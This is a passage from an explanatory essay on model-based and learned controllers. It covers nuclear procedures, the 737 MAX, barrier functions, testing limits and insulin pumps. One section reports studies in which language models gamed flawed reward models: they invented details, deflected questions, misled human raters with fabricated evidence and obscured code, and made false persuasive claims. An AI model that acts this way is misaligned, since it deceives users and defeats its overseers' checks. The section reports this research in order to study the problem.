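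The rule is sound in an intact system, where a high level means plenty of water. With the valve open, the pressure dropped so far that water began to boil in the reactor, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose while the system was emptying. More than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, and about half the core eventually melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

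Like a kiln controller's rules stored without their reasons, this rule did not state that it depended on there being no leak. The missing model was simply that water's boiling point depends on its pressure, and the control room had readings of both temperature and pressure.

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the water because the level was rising. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators shut off the leak after about 20 minutes. The commission found that an engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well have damaged the core, but no corrected instruction reached the operators at Three Mile Island. An engineer can update a rule as easily as a number in an equation, but either correction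 has to reach the people or machines that use it.

### Procedures after 1979

Within two weeks of the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told operators of similar reactors not to rely on the pressuriser level alone. Once the emergency pumps had started, operators were generally to leave them on for at least 20 minutes, and until the water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. Operators can still follow this rule without calculating anything, but its temperature threshold comes from the physics of boiling, so it works for a stuck valve, a burst pipe or any other leak that lets the water boil.

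The older emergency procedures were event-oriented, so operators had to work out what had happened before they could follow the instructions for that event. The newer ones start from symptoms, or from functions the plant has to keep up, such as cooling the core. Operators can begin to restore cooling before they know why they lost it. According to the NRC's *Inspection Procedure for Upgraded Emergency Operating Procedures*, a December 1982 requirement meant every plant had to submit a package for upgrading its procedures, and audits began in 1984.

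*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on these changes, found that the new approach could in theory produce effective guidelines. It also raised the concern that different accidents may share symptoms, in which case a rule based on those symptoms will prescribe the same action for all of them, even if it is wrong for some. Rules based on symptoms work in more situations, but somebody still has to use a model of the plant to check which accidents look alike and whether they need the same response.

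### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX had a model, but part of it was false. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both accidents the sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

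Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the tail when it shouldn't, as the US National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem at once, pull back on the controls, correct the tail's position with a switch, and if necessary follow a memorised procedure to cut power to the motor, so it rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

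Boeing's engineers tested MCAS in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would have done, but they didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger it. In the real flights, that fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to make sense of all this while the nose kept dropping, and they didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. The test pilots' judgement may have been sound for what they saw in the simulator, but the simulation didn't include these other warnings.

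Because the assumption was explicit, investigators could identify it and say exactly how it had failed. But nobody had corrected it beforehand, despite evidence against it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, compared with the usual assumption of about 4 seconds, and had found the result "catastrophic". Writing an assumption down lets people test it, but the test only helps if it includes the conditions in which the assumption might be false.

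The redesign that US regulators approved in 2020 makes the aircraft safe for a wider range of pilot responses. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose is too high, and can't push harder than a pilot can pull. Boeing could have replaced its 4-second estimate of pilot response time with a better one, but a design that depends less on the estimate is safer if the new figure is also wrong.

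### Searching for a judge's mistakes

In both accidents, chance events exposed the flaw. A program that optimises a score can expose a flaw without bad luck, because an error that gives a behaviour too high a score also makes the program more likely to choose that behaviour.

A learned judge, which AI researchers usually call a reward model, is a program that predicts experts' verdicts. Suppose its score for a chatbot's reply is the reply's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. When a reply scores unusually high, on average half of its excess over the average score is quality and half is error. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger and larger set therefore still improves quality, but by only half as much as the score rises. But if the judge greatly overrates a few rare replies, a long enough search will find one, and nearly all of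 its excess score will be error.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small exact example of optimising a flawed judge's score. When the judge overrated rare, poor outputs, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. When the judge's biggest error was on an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start. A common precaution is to limit how far training can change a system's behaviour. A search limited in this way did fairly well with the first judge, ending at a true reward of 0.60. With the second judge, it ended at a true reward of only 0.04 while the judge's score was 0.87, because reaching the overrated output took little change in behaviour.

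The classic measurements are by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They measured how far optimisation had moved a language model's replies from their starting point by a quantity called the KL divergence, K. When the system simply picked the best-scoring of several replies, true quality followed the curve

quality gain = d(α − βd), where d = √K

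and α and β depend on the judge. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

More verdicts from experts push the limit outwards, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality between replies, M is the number of comparisons behind the judge, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given question. Picking the best of 256 replies corresponds to a K of about 4.5, which would allow a gain of up to 3σ. If p is 0.001, a thousand comparisons limit the gain to 1.5σ, so much of that search is wasted or worse. With a million comparisons the limit is 3.9σ, and the data no longer hold the search back. To double the amount of optimisation that the data will support,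 a builder has to collect roughly the square of the number of comparisons. Experiments with language models fitted the same general form closely.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured what the unearned part of a score consists of. They trained small language models from two families, Qwen and Llama, against learned judges built from the same two families. A pair of larger reward models stood in for true quality. The share of the judge's score that quality didn't back up is

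1 − (rise in quality) / (rise in judge's score)

In one run this share grew from 7% early in training to 39% at the end, as quality levelled off and the judge's score kept climbing. Across all the combinations it ended between 41% and 66%. Quality reached a plateau and didn't collapse, which the researchers attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the starting behaviour. These figures would not reveal any flaw that the larger reward models share with the judges, though language models from another family agreed with the larger reward models on about 86% of pairs.

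The two judges were equally accurate on ordinary test data but produced very different chatbots. The researchers asked each chatbot ordinary factual questions, then questions about nonexistent laws, novels, towns and the like.

| Chatbot | Training | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions not answered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before optimisation | 41% | 10% | 83% |
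| Qwen | Qwen judge | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama judge | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before optimisation | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen judge | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama judge | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither judge could check facts. The Qwen judge gave higher scores to confident detail, so chatbots trained on it made things up. The Llama judge gave higher scores to replies that looked diligent, so chatbots trained on it explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Both judges also failed to mark down replies that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, but that habit hardly changed during training because neither judge rewarded it. A judge's accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to what a system will learn from it, and a builder needs to know which mistakes the judge rewards.

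### When the judges are people

These chatbots exploited programs that imitate people's verdicts. If the people themselves could still spot the bad replies, they could reject them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to mislead their judges under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on learned human verdicts. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After the models were trained, people approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more of their work, although the share that was correct barely changed. People accepted wrong answers about the stories 24 points more often and wrong programs 18 points more often. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence, and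 to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try.

A later ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the experiment's training software cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The learned judge was not given the story at all. A model that can't work out the answer can improve its score only by sounding right. When the critics supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

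They repeated only one of the three set-ups and none of the human judging, and the change of model may explain part of the difference. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their results suggest that this incentive matters most when a system cannot score highly by answering honestly. This may be common in practice, since people often ask AI systems to judge questions that neither the system nor the rater can settle.

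*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a later study that deliberately removed the honest way to earn reward. Models were rewarded only for how far they shifted a listener's belief, and after 100 training steps the number of false claims they made to a stubborn listener had risen from about one per game to more than six. Few developers would reward persuasion alone, but raters who can't check a reply reward something close to it.

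One response is to let raters see what follows from a reply before they judge it. *RLHS* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, people's comparisons approach the true usefulness of a system's behaviour as they see more of its consequences, with the error shrinking exponentially in the number of steps. As in other schemes where people judge predicted behaviour, their judgements are only as reliable as the simulation. The approach also conflicts with the research on MONA, which advises against basing approval on outcomes. Hindsight helps when a reply looks good at first and turns out badly, but it is less useful, and may do harm, when the system can also influence how the outcome looks.

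### Planning inside a learned model

A planner that searches a learned dynamics model can fail in much the same way, since a plan may score highest because it is good or because the model overestimates how well it would work.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how often a planner's plans succeed as its search continues. In one task, an agent must get through a door between two rooms. The planner tries 300 sequences of actions in the model, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, generates 300 more similar to those, and repeats. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator that served as the real world. The predicted result kept improving throughout, but the plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after the standard 30 and 28% after 60.

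The model's predicted final states for failed plans looked just like real ones, and its predicted cost distinguished failures from successes hardly better than guessing. Keeping the actions within the range of the training data helped only partly, because ordinary actions can also combine into a sequence whose outcome the model predicts wrongly. On this task the flaw came from the data, where some recorded positions didn't match the images.

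The effect is common but not universal. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in the search, while the other six lost 8% or less. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) adds some reassuring evidence. Results fell short of predictions by similar amounts for all the planners in the study, including the new one, which follows the model's gradients and so might be expected to head straight for the model's errors. The new planner combined with sampling was no worse than sampling alone.

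*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a good enough model could avoid the problem. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real world ranks them the other way round. For example, a model that assumes dry-road braking ranks braking at 30 m above braking at 60 m because the car arrives sooner, but in the rain the car that brakes at 30 m crashes. The paper's main theorem shows that if a controller can choose from a sufficiently wide range of policies, a model either ranks them all exactly as the world does or reverses at least one pair. The only exception is a model that ranks every policy equally. The theorem doesn't show that the reversed pair matters or that a planner will find it.

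The same paper compares flawed models with flawed reward functions. For a short list of policies, there is nearly always some imperfect reward function that doesn't reverse any of their rankings, but there may be no such imperfect model. A model does allow a safe planning horizon, a number of steps within which its errors can't reverse any ranking by more than a chosen amount. At the extreme, an agent that optimises only immediate reward can't exploit a dynamics model because it never uses one to look ahead, and MONA's short-sighted agents come close to this.

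### Trying the plan out

When a program optimises a judge's score or a model's prediction, that number keeps rising after the real results have stopped improving. How easily someone can detect this depends on which of the two the program optimises.

An engineer can compare a predicted state with the real one. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot arm whose model predicted that grasps that missed a cube would pick it up. The researchers ran the planner, recorded the failures, and retrained both the model and the planner on them. Success on the harder problems rose from 67% to 85% with one model and from 83% to 89% with another. From each failure, the researchers could learn both that the plan was bad and what the model should have predicted.

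Tian and colleagues found a partial check that doesn't require carrying out the plan. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total movement needed to get from one to the other. If the planned actions don't add up to that movement, the plan loses points. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%. The check works because a plan contains both the actions and their predicted effects, which can be tested against each other. A judge's score can't be tested this way because it is a single number.

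Correcting a learned judge requires better judgements than its own. Wang, Du and colleagues checked a random share of replies during training, replaced the judge's score with the true quality, and subtracted a penalty when the two differed greatly. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, even when the average penalty was the same. When the checks followed a predictable rule, the models showed slight signs of learning to stay just under the threshold. The true quality came easily from another program in this experiment, but for advice to patients it would come from physicians with plenty of time or from following up the patients.

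If a car's model overestimates the grip on one wet bend, a program that searches for the fastest route will tend to choose that bend. A plan that is harmless in a simulator may be disastrous on a road, so the safe way to discover the error is to drive the bend slowly first and measure the grip. A builder who relies on a learned judge can do something similar by pausing training at several points and asking careful experts, who have more time than the original raters, to judge samples from each. Training should end at the point where the experts' ratings no longer rise with the judge's score.

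## What can be guaranteed with and without a model

Careful expert checks of sampled behaviour can show when training has gone too far, but the samples will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million hours. If such a failure could kill people, whoever approves the controller needs either a proof that it keeps the system out of danger or a very long record of safe operation. Proofs normally start from a model of the dynamics, but several research groups have tried to reduce how much of that model they need by learning from experts.

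### A score that must not fall below zero

Control engineers often prove safety with a barrier function, h. This is a score for each state that is positive in safe states, zero at their edge and negative beyond it. The controller must always have an action that keeps the score from falling below zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require an available action in every state for which

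ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the score's rate of change, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The score may fall quickly while it is high, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero.

For the braking car, a suitable score is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. If the car's acceleration is a, then

ḣ = −v(1 + a/b)

Under full braking, a = −b and ḣ = 0, so the car always has a safe action as long as h isn't negative. The table assumes a speed of 20 m/s, b = 8 m/s², and an α that lets h fall each second by at most its current value.

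| Gap | h | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | Hold its speed or brake |
| 35 m | 10 m | Brake at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 30 m | 5 m | Brake at 6 m/s² or harder |
| 25 m | 0 m | Brake at 8 m/s² |

A safety filter applies this rule to another controller's requests and changes them as little as possible. At 30 m, if the driving program requests a constant speed, the filter brakes at 6 m/s² instead.

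The gap d can't serve as the barrier function, because it can still be positive when a crash has become certain. Getting from d to h requires predicting what braking will achieve. In a general method described by Ames and colleagues, the engineer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as rapid braking, predicts the path it would produce from each state, and takes the smallest gap along that path as the score. For this car the result is d − v²/(2b).

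The filter also needs the dynamics to calculate ḣ for each proposed action. On the wet road, for example, where the software still uses b = 8 m/s², it would calculate that full braking from 20 m/s keeps h constant, when h is actually falling at 10 m/s.

### Barriers learned from demonstrations

As far as Robey, Hu and colleagues knew, *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) was the first paper to learn barrier functions from data with a proof of safety. The method fits a barrier function, a score that is positive around the states experts visited and negative in a layer surrounding them. It also checks, for each expert action, that the score doesn't fall too fast. That check uses the equations of motion, which the method assumes are known.

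A program can check only a finite number of states, so Robey and colleagues limit how steeply the score can change. If it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every sampled state in the outer layer scores −0.3 or less, then every state less than 0.15 from a sample scores below zero. With enough samples, the proof covers the whole layer.

The number of samples needed grows rapidly with the number of variables in the state. Spacing samples at a sixtieth of a region's width takes 3,600 samples for two variables and about 47 billion for six, the number of variables in Robey and colleagues' simulation of two aircraft avoiding each other. Expert demonstrations help by narrowing the region to cover, but Robey and colleagues verified all the conditions of their theorem only in an example with two variables.

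They also advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from unsafe states, which records of careful driving rarely show.

Newer methods can avoid checking individual samples. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on whole sets of states at a time. If the training error reaches zero, this proves the barrier valid without a separate round of verification. The proof still applies only to the system described by the equations.

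Most work with neural networks gives up the proof. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds on Qadri and colleagues' result that safe demonstrations can reveal the unsafe set. The method compares the expert's paths with those of a controller that ignores safety, and infers which states the expert was avoiding. It uses those states to label simulated paths as safe or unsafe, then trains a barrier function on the labels. The method doesn't require anyone to specify the failure set, but it needs the dynamics to simulate the paths, train the barrier and run the filter.

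Yang and Sibai measured how often each system entered its failure set, and compared the results with those of a barrier trained on correct labels:

| Simulated system | Failures with inferred labels | Failures with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0% | 0% |
| Pendulum balanced upright | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car with a fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Drone | 17.1% | 1.5% |

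The robot that can stop instantly is the easiest case because its unsafe set is the same as its failure set. The drone has momentum and six state variables, and the inferred labels did much worse than the correct ones in that case. Part of the gap came from a shortcut that saved training time, and without it the drone's failure rate was 9.3%. The experts were controllers with barrier functions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with human demonstrations.

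### Scoring actions as well as states

An ordinary barrier function scores states, so a filter has to predict the next state before it can evaluate an action. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each combination of state and action. The two kinds of score are related in the same way as V and Q in reinforcement learning. The learned score already includes the prediction, so the filter can reject a dangerous action without a dynamics model.

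For one version of the method, which learns from an expert controller, He and colleagues assume that from some set of starting states the expert always stays within the safety limits and reaches a safe end state in a fixed time. They give emergency braking as an example. The program needs many records of a state, an action and the state that followed, but it doesn't need the expert's formula or the equations of motion.

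Their theorem says how much error the learned score can contain. If its conditions hold everywhere to within ε, the controller stays safe provided the engineers tighten the safety limits by at least

2ε/(1 − β)

where β is a setting between 0 and 1. In a simulated vehicle with four obstacles, ε was 0.083 and β was 0.1, which requires a margin of 0.184. The researchers used 0.2.

This proof needs no equations of motion, but its premise is hard to establish. He and colleagues checked ε on their training samples, then argued statistically that it held elsewhere with high confidence. Such an argument can limit the share of states where the error exceeds ε, but the theorem requires the error to stay within ε in every state. A program searching for high scores might find the states where it doesn't.

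The expert's weaknesses also carry over to the filter. From one starting position the expert drove into an obstacle, so the filter that learned from it treated a collision from there as unavoidable and couldn't prevent it. A filter that learned by trial and error avoided the obstacle from the same position.

He and colleagues used this trial-and-error version in their main test because it covered more starting states, although their theorem doesn't apply to it. They tested it with four driving programs, each from 141 starting states. Without a filter, the programs stayed safe in 58% to 82% of runs. With it, three were safe in every run and the fourth in 96%. A rival filter, which first learned a dynamics model and then a barrier, kept them safe in only 79% to 89% of runs, probably because the errors of the two steps added up. Starting with a model can therefore make a filter less safe when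 the model must be learned.

The method works without a model only once the controller is running. Its training data must include actions that break the safety limits, and the researchers suggest collecting these in a simulator. Somebody has to build that simulator and show that it resembles the real system.

Other methods replace the equations with assumptions about their form. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of certificates learned from data, some assume that the system is linear, and others that its nonlinear parts belong to a particular class. An engineer can then prove something about states outside the data, but has to know enough about the system to justify the assumption.

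### Learning from observation alone

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, require even less from the expert. Their program uses only the states the expert visited, not the expert's actions. It trains a score to be positive in those states and negative in the learner's, while a condition like the one on ḣ shapes how the score changes from one state to the next. It then trains the learner to reach higher scores, and repeats both steps.

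This assumes that everything the expert does is safe and everything the learner does is unsafe. The second assumption becomes less accurate as the learner improves, because the learner visits more of the same states as the expert. Vishwakarma and colleagues derive their training objective mathematically but don't prove that a robot trained with it avoids collisions.

They tested it on a small real car, with five runs in each of four obstacle layouts:

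| Method | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no barrier | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Learned policy, with barrier | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Planner, no barrier | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Planner, with barrier | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The barrier clearly helped, but a safe car is of little use if it almost never arrives. In a simulated maze, one of the three methods without a barrier also had no collisions, so avoiding collisions doesn't always depend on a barrier.

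The expert had driven in a room with no obstacles, so the demonstrations supplied the route but can't have taught the car to avoid obstacles. The car learned that from its own runs in a simulator with obstacles in random positions. The planner also used equations for how the car steers, and a motion-capture system gave the car the obstacles' positions.

### Checking a learned policy against a model

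An earlier method, described in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017), uses an explicit model. A program infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations and finds a policy that performs about as well as the expert. Zhou and Li then pass the policy to a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a formal model. Their method has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which Dalrymple and colleagues later made the parts of guaranteed safe AI.

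Their first example shows why the check is necessary. An agent crosses a grid of 64 squares, some of them unsafe, and moves at random 20% of the time. The expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe square within 64 steps, but this never happened in the 10,000 crossings used as demonstrations. The program learned where the goal was but not that any squares were dangerous, and its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one.

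When a policy's probability of entering an unsafe square exceeds the limit, the model checker returns a set of paths that together prove the violation. The program uses these paths as bad examples and looks for a policy that resembles the expert's but avoids them. The new policy's probability of entering an unsafe square was 19.0% with a limit of 20%, and 4.2% with a limit of 5%. At the 5% limit, the policy was much safer than the expert's.

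Zhou and Li prove that the final policy always meets the limit, provided they can start from a policy that does. Such a policy is often easy to find, since the agent can simply stay where it is. However, a strict limit reduces performance. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, imitation alone kept the pole up for an average of 165 steps out of 200, with a 49.1% chance of breaking the safety rule. A 10% limit on that chance reduced it to 7.2% and the average to 136 steps, and a 5% limit reduced them to 0.04% and 83 steps.

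The proof covers only the model. The dynamics were unknown for the pole and for a third task, in which a car climbs a hill, so Zhou and Li built the model from sampled data. They counted the steps by running the policies in the original simulator but took the probabilities of breaking the rule from the sampled model. The 0.04% figure could therefore be wrong if the samples missed something, and running the policies in the simulator would have been a simple way to check it.

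### What testing alone can show

Without a trustworthy model, the evidence has to come from running the controller. If it fails at a constant rate of p per hour, the probability of N hours without a failure is about e^(−pN). This is 5% when pN is about 3, so after N hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

3/N

The same formula works for separate trials. The best results from He and colleagues, with no failures in 141 runs, are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%. For the small car's 20 runs, the limit is about 14%. Neither failure rate would be acceptable for a vehicle carrying passengers.

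| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 machines running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

A single failure raises the requirement from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. The engineers would then fix the fault, which strictly speaking would give them a new controller with no operating record.

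The limit also applies only while conditions stay the same. Suppose a controller never fails on dry roads but fails once every 10,000 hours on ice. Its overall rate is one failure in a million hours where roads are icy for 1% of driving hours, but one in about 33,000 where they are icy for 30%. Engineers could not predict the higher rate from the first record, however long, unless they had separated the icy hours from the rest. They can collect hours faster in a simulator, but the limit then applies only to failures in the simulator, which is a dynamics model.

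A model can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the braking car has a proven safety filter that assumes b is at least 6 m/s², and that the car needs an emergency stop at most once every 1,000 hours. Testers make 3,000 hard stops, and the brakes always reach 6 m/s². The probability of a shortfall is then below 1 in 1,000 per stop, which means less than one failure in a million hours from this cause. The hard stops take a few weeks on a test track, whereas showing the same failure rate through driving alone would take three million hours.

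The engineers could also stage 3,000 emergencies for a car trained on drivers' labels. But those emergencies would have to resemble the ones the car will meet, with the right mixture of speeds and gaps, because nothing guarantees that a network which brakes correctly at 20 m/s will also brake correctly at 23 m/s. With the filter, the proof covers every speed and gap, so the engineers can concentrate on testing the brakes. They still have to test the other assumptions, such as the accuracy of the sensors, and include worn brakes and wet roads among the hard stops.

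### What regulators ask for

Regulators don't always require a model. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers high-risk uses of AI, such as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, but doesn't require an explicit dynamics model or a proof of safety for these systems. Article 9 requires developers to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. Other articles require representative data, human oversight, monitoring after the system goes into use, and documentation of the assumptions behind the main design choices.

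The Act doesn't specify the threshold. Under guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic failure should be no more likely than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers couldn't fly enough hours to show that, so they also analyse how each part can fail and what would follow, which is a form of modelling.

A developer who has only experts' judgements and test results could, within days, meet a threshold of one failure in 1,000 hours. For a threshold of one in a million hours, the developer would need years of operation by a whole fleet, or a way to make failures less harmful. Article 15 of the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans for this purpose. But designing a backup for the braking car requires knowing how far from the obstacle the backup must take over, which depends on the brakes.

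## Evidence from medicine: insulin pumps and medical chatbots

Developers can test a medical controller by giving it to some patients and not to others, then comparing the two groups' health, which would be hard to do with a kiln or a car. Engineers have built automatic insulin pumps both from models of the body and from clinicians' dosing rules, so trials of these pumps come close to testing the two approaches on the same task. Companies that build medical chatbots often rely on physicians' judgements of the replies, with no model of what happens to the patient afterwards. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether the chatbots' advice makes patients healthier.

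### What an insulin pump has to decide

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Without enough insulin, glucose stays high and damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. Too much insulin makes glucose fall too low (hypoglycaemia), and the person may become confused or lose consciousness. An automated insulin system has a sensor that measures glucose under the skin about every five minutes, a pump, and a program that sets the dose. Most commercial systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still enters meal information. Trials usually report time in range, the percentage of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L).

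A pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Someone at 120 mg/dL may seem fine and still be heading for hypoglycaemia because of an earlier dose, much as the car at 24 m was certain to crash. Unlike the car's crash, the hypoglycaemia can still be prevented if the person eats, but the pump can't do that for them.

### Dosing from a forecast

A model-predictive controller contains equations for how quickly insulin reaches the blood, how far it lowers glucose, and how fast a meal raises it. After each sensor reading, the program estimates the body's current state, including how much insulin from earlier doses is still active. It predicts glucose over the next few hours for many possible series of doses and chooses the series with the lowest cost. A simple cost is

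J = Σ (Gₖ − G\*)² + λ Σ (uₖ − u₀)²

where Gₖ is the predicted glucose at step k, G\* is the target, uₖ is the dose, u₀ is the person's usual background dose, and λ sets how strongly the program avoids departing from it. Designers can add an extra penalty for low glucose. The pump delivers only the first dose in the series, and five minutes later the program starts again with a new reading.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL over about four hours. Their glucose is 200, the target is 110, and they aren't eating. Lowering it by 90 takes 1.8 units. But if 1.2 units from an earlier dose are still active, those will bring glucose down to 140, and the person needs only 0.6 units more. A program that ignored the active insulin would give the full 1.8 units, and glucose would end up at 50 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The beer game players made the same mistake when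 they reordered beer that was already on its way.

The amount that one unit of insulin lowers glucose varies between people and changes with exercise and illness. If it were 70 mg/dL that day instead of 50, the same doses would bring glucose to 74 mg/dL, only just in range. The program can limit the drop by reducing the background dose once new readings show glucose falling faster than predicted.

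### Dosing from clinicians' rules

A fuzzy controller stores dosing practice instead of equations. *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* describes a design in which an expert diabetes clinician sets the rules in advance. The rules use the glucose level, its rate of change, and its acceleration, which is how fast that rate is changing. One rule might call for a large extra dose when glucose is high and rising fast, and another for no extra dose when it is high but falling fast. The program combines the rules according to how well each one fits the current readings, as the steam engine's controller did.

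Rules of this kind include a rough forecast. If glucose is G, its rate of change is s and its acceleration is a, then after t minutes it will be roughly

G + st + at²/2

Glucose that is at 180 mg/dL and rising by 2 mg/dL a minute would reach 240 mg/dL in half an hour. If the rise is also slowing by 0.1 mg/dL per minute every minute, glucose would be at only 195 mg/dL by then. A clinician who prescribes less insulin in the second case has accounted for the slowing without writing an equation.

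MD-Logic is the best-known fuzzy controller for insulin. Its developers at Schneider Children's Medical Center of Israel designed it to imitate how clinicians treat patients. The program reads the pump's records so it can account for insulin already given. It changes the background dose and delivers extra doses to correct high glucose.

### Trials of the two kinds of pump

Moshe Phillip and colleagues published the main early trial of MD-Logic in 2013. At diabetes camps, 56 children and adolescents spent one night with MD-Logic and another with an ordinary pump and sensor, in random order. *Coming of age*, a 2016 review, reports 7 hypoglycaemic events with MD-Logic and 22 without it, counting only those with glucose below 3.5 mmol/L (63 mg/dL) for at least ten minutes. The difference is large, but each child spent only one night on each treatment, with medical staff close by. Two other camp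 studies in the review, with about 20 participants each, found no significant difference in time in range between an automated system and the alternative.

The main trial of Control-IQ, a pump system that forecasts glucose, was much longer, following 168 people aged 14 to 71 for six months. Of these, 112 used Control-IQ and 56 used an ordinary pump and sensor. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the control group. The Control-IQ group also spent less time in hypoglycaemia, and everyone completed the trial.

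Both results favour automation over a pump that the patient adjusts, but they can't show which program is better. The trials differed in patients' ages, length and what they measured. There is also much less evidence about fuzzy control. *Artificial pancreas treatment for outpatients with type 1 diabetes*, a 2018 review, found that most trials had used model-predictive control and only four had used fuzzy logic, all with MD-Logic.

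The time of day also affects how much these systems help. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combines three trials that reported day and night separately, using a stricter range of 70 to 140 mg/dL. Control-IQ added 14.7 percentage points to time in that range at night but only 7.6 during the day, when people eat and exercise. The MD-Logic camp trial took place entirely at night, so it tested clinicians' rules under the easier conditions.

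### Pumps that mix the approaches

Among commercial insulin pumps, Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX use model-predictive control, while Control-IQ combines prediction with rules. It forecasts glucose half an hour ahead and compares the forecast with fixed thresholds, reducing insulin if the forecast is low and increasing it if the forecast is high. The Sendai trains similarly applied drivers' criteria to predicted stops.

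The MiniMed 780G combines fuzzy logic with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) algorithm (Bombaci, Passanisi and colleagues, 2025, *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents*). A PID controller adds up three weighted terms: how far glucose is from the target now, how far it has been from the target over time, and how fast it is changing. The basic formula does not predict future glucose, though engineers may use a model of the body to choose the weights.

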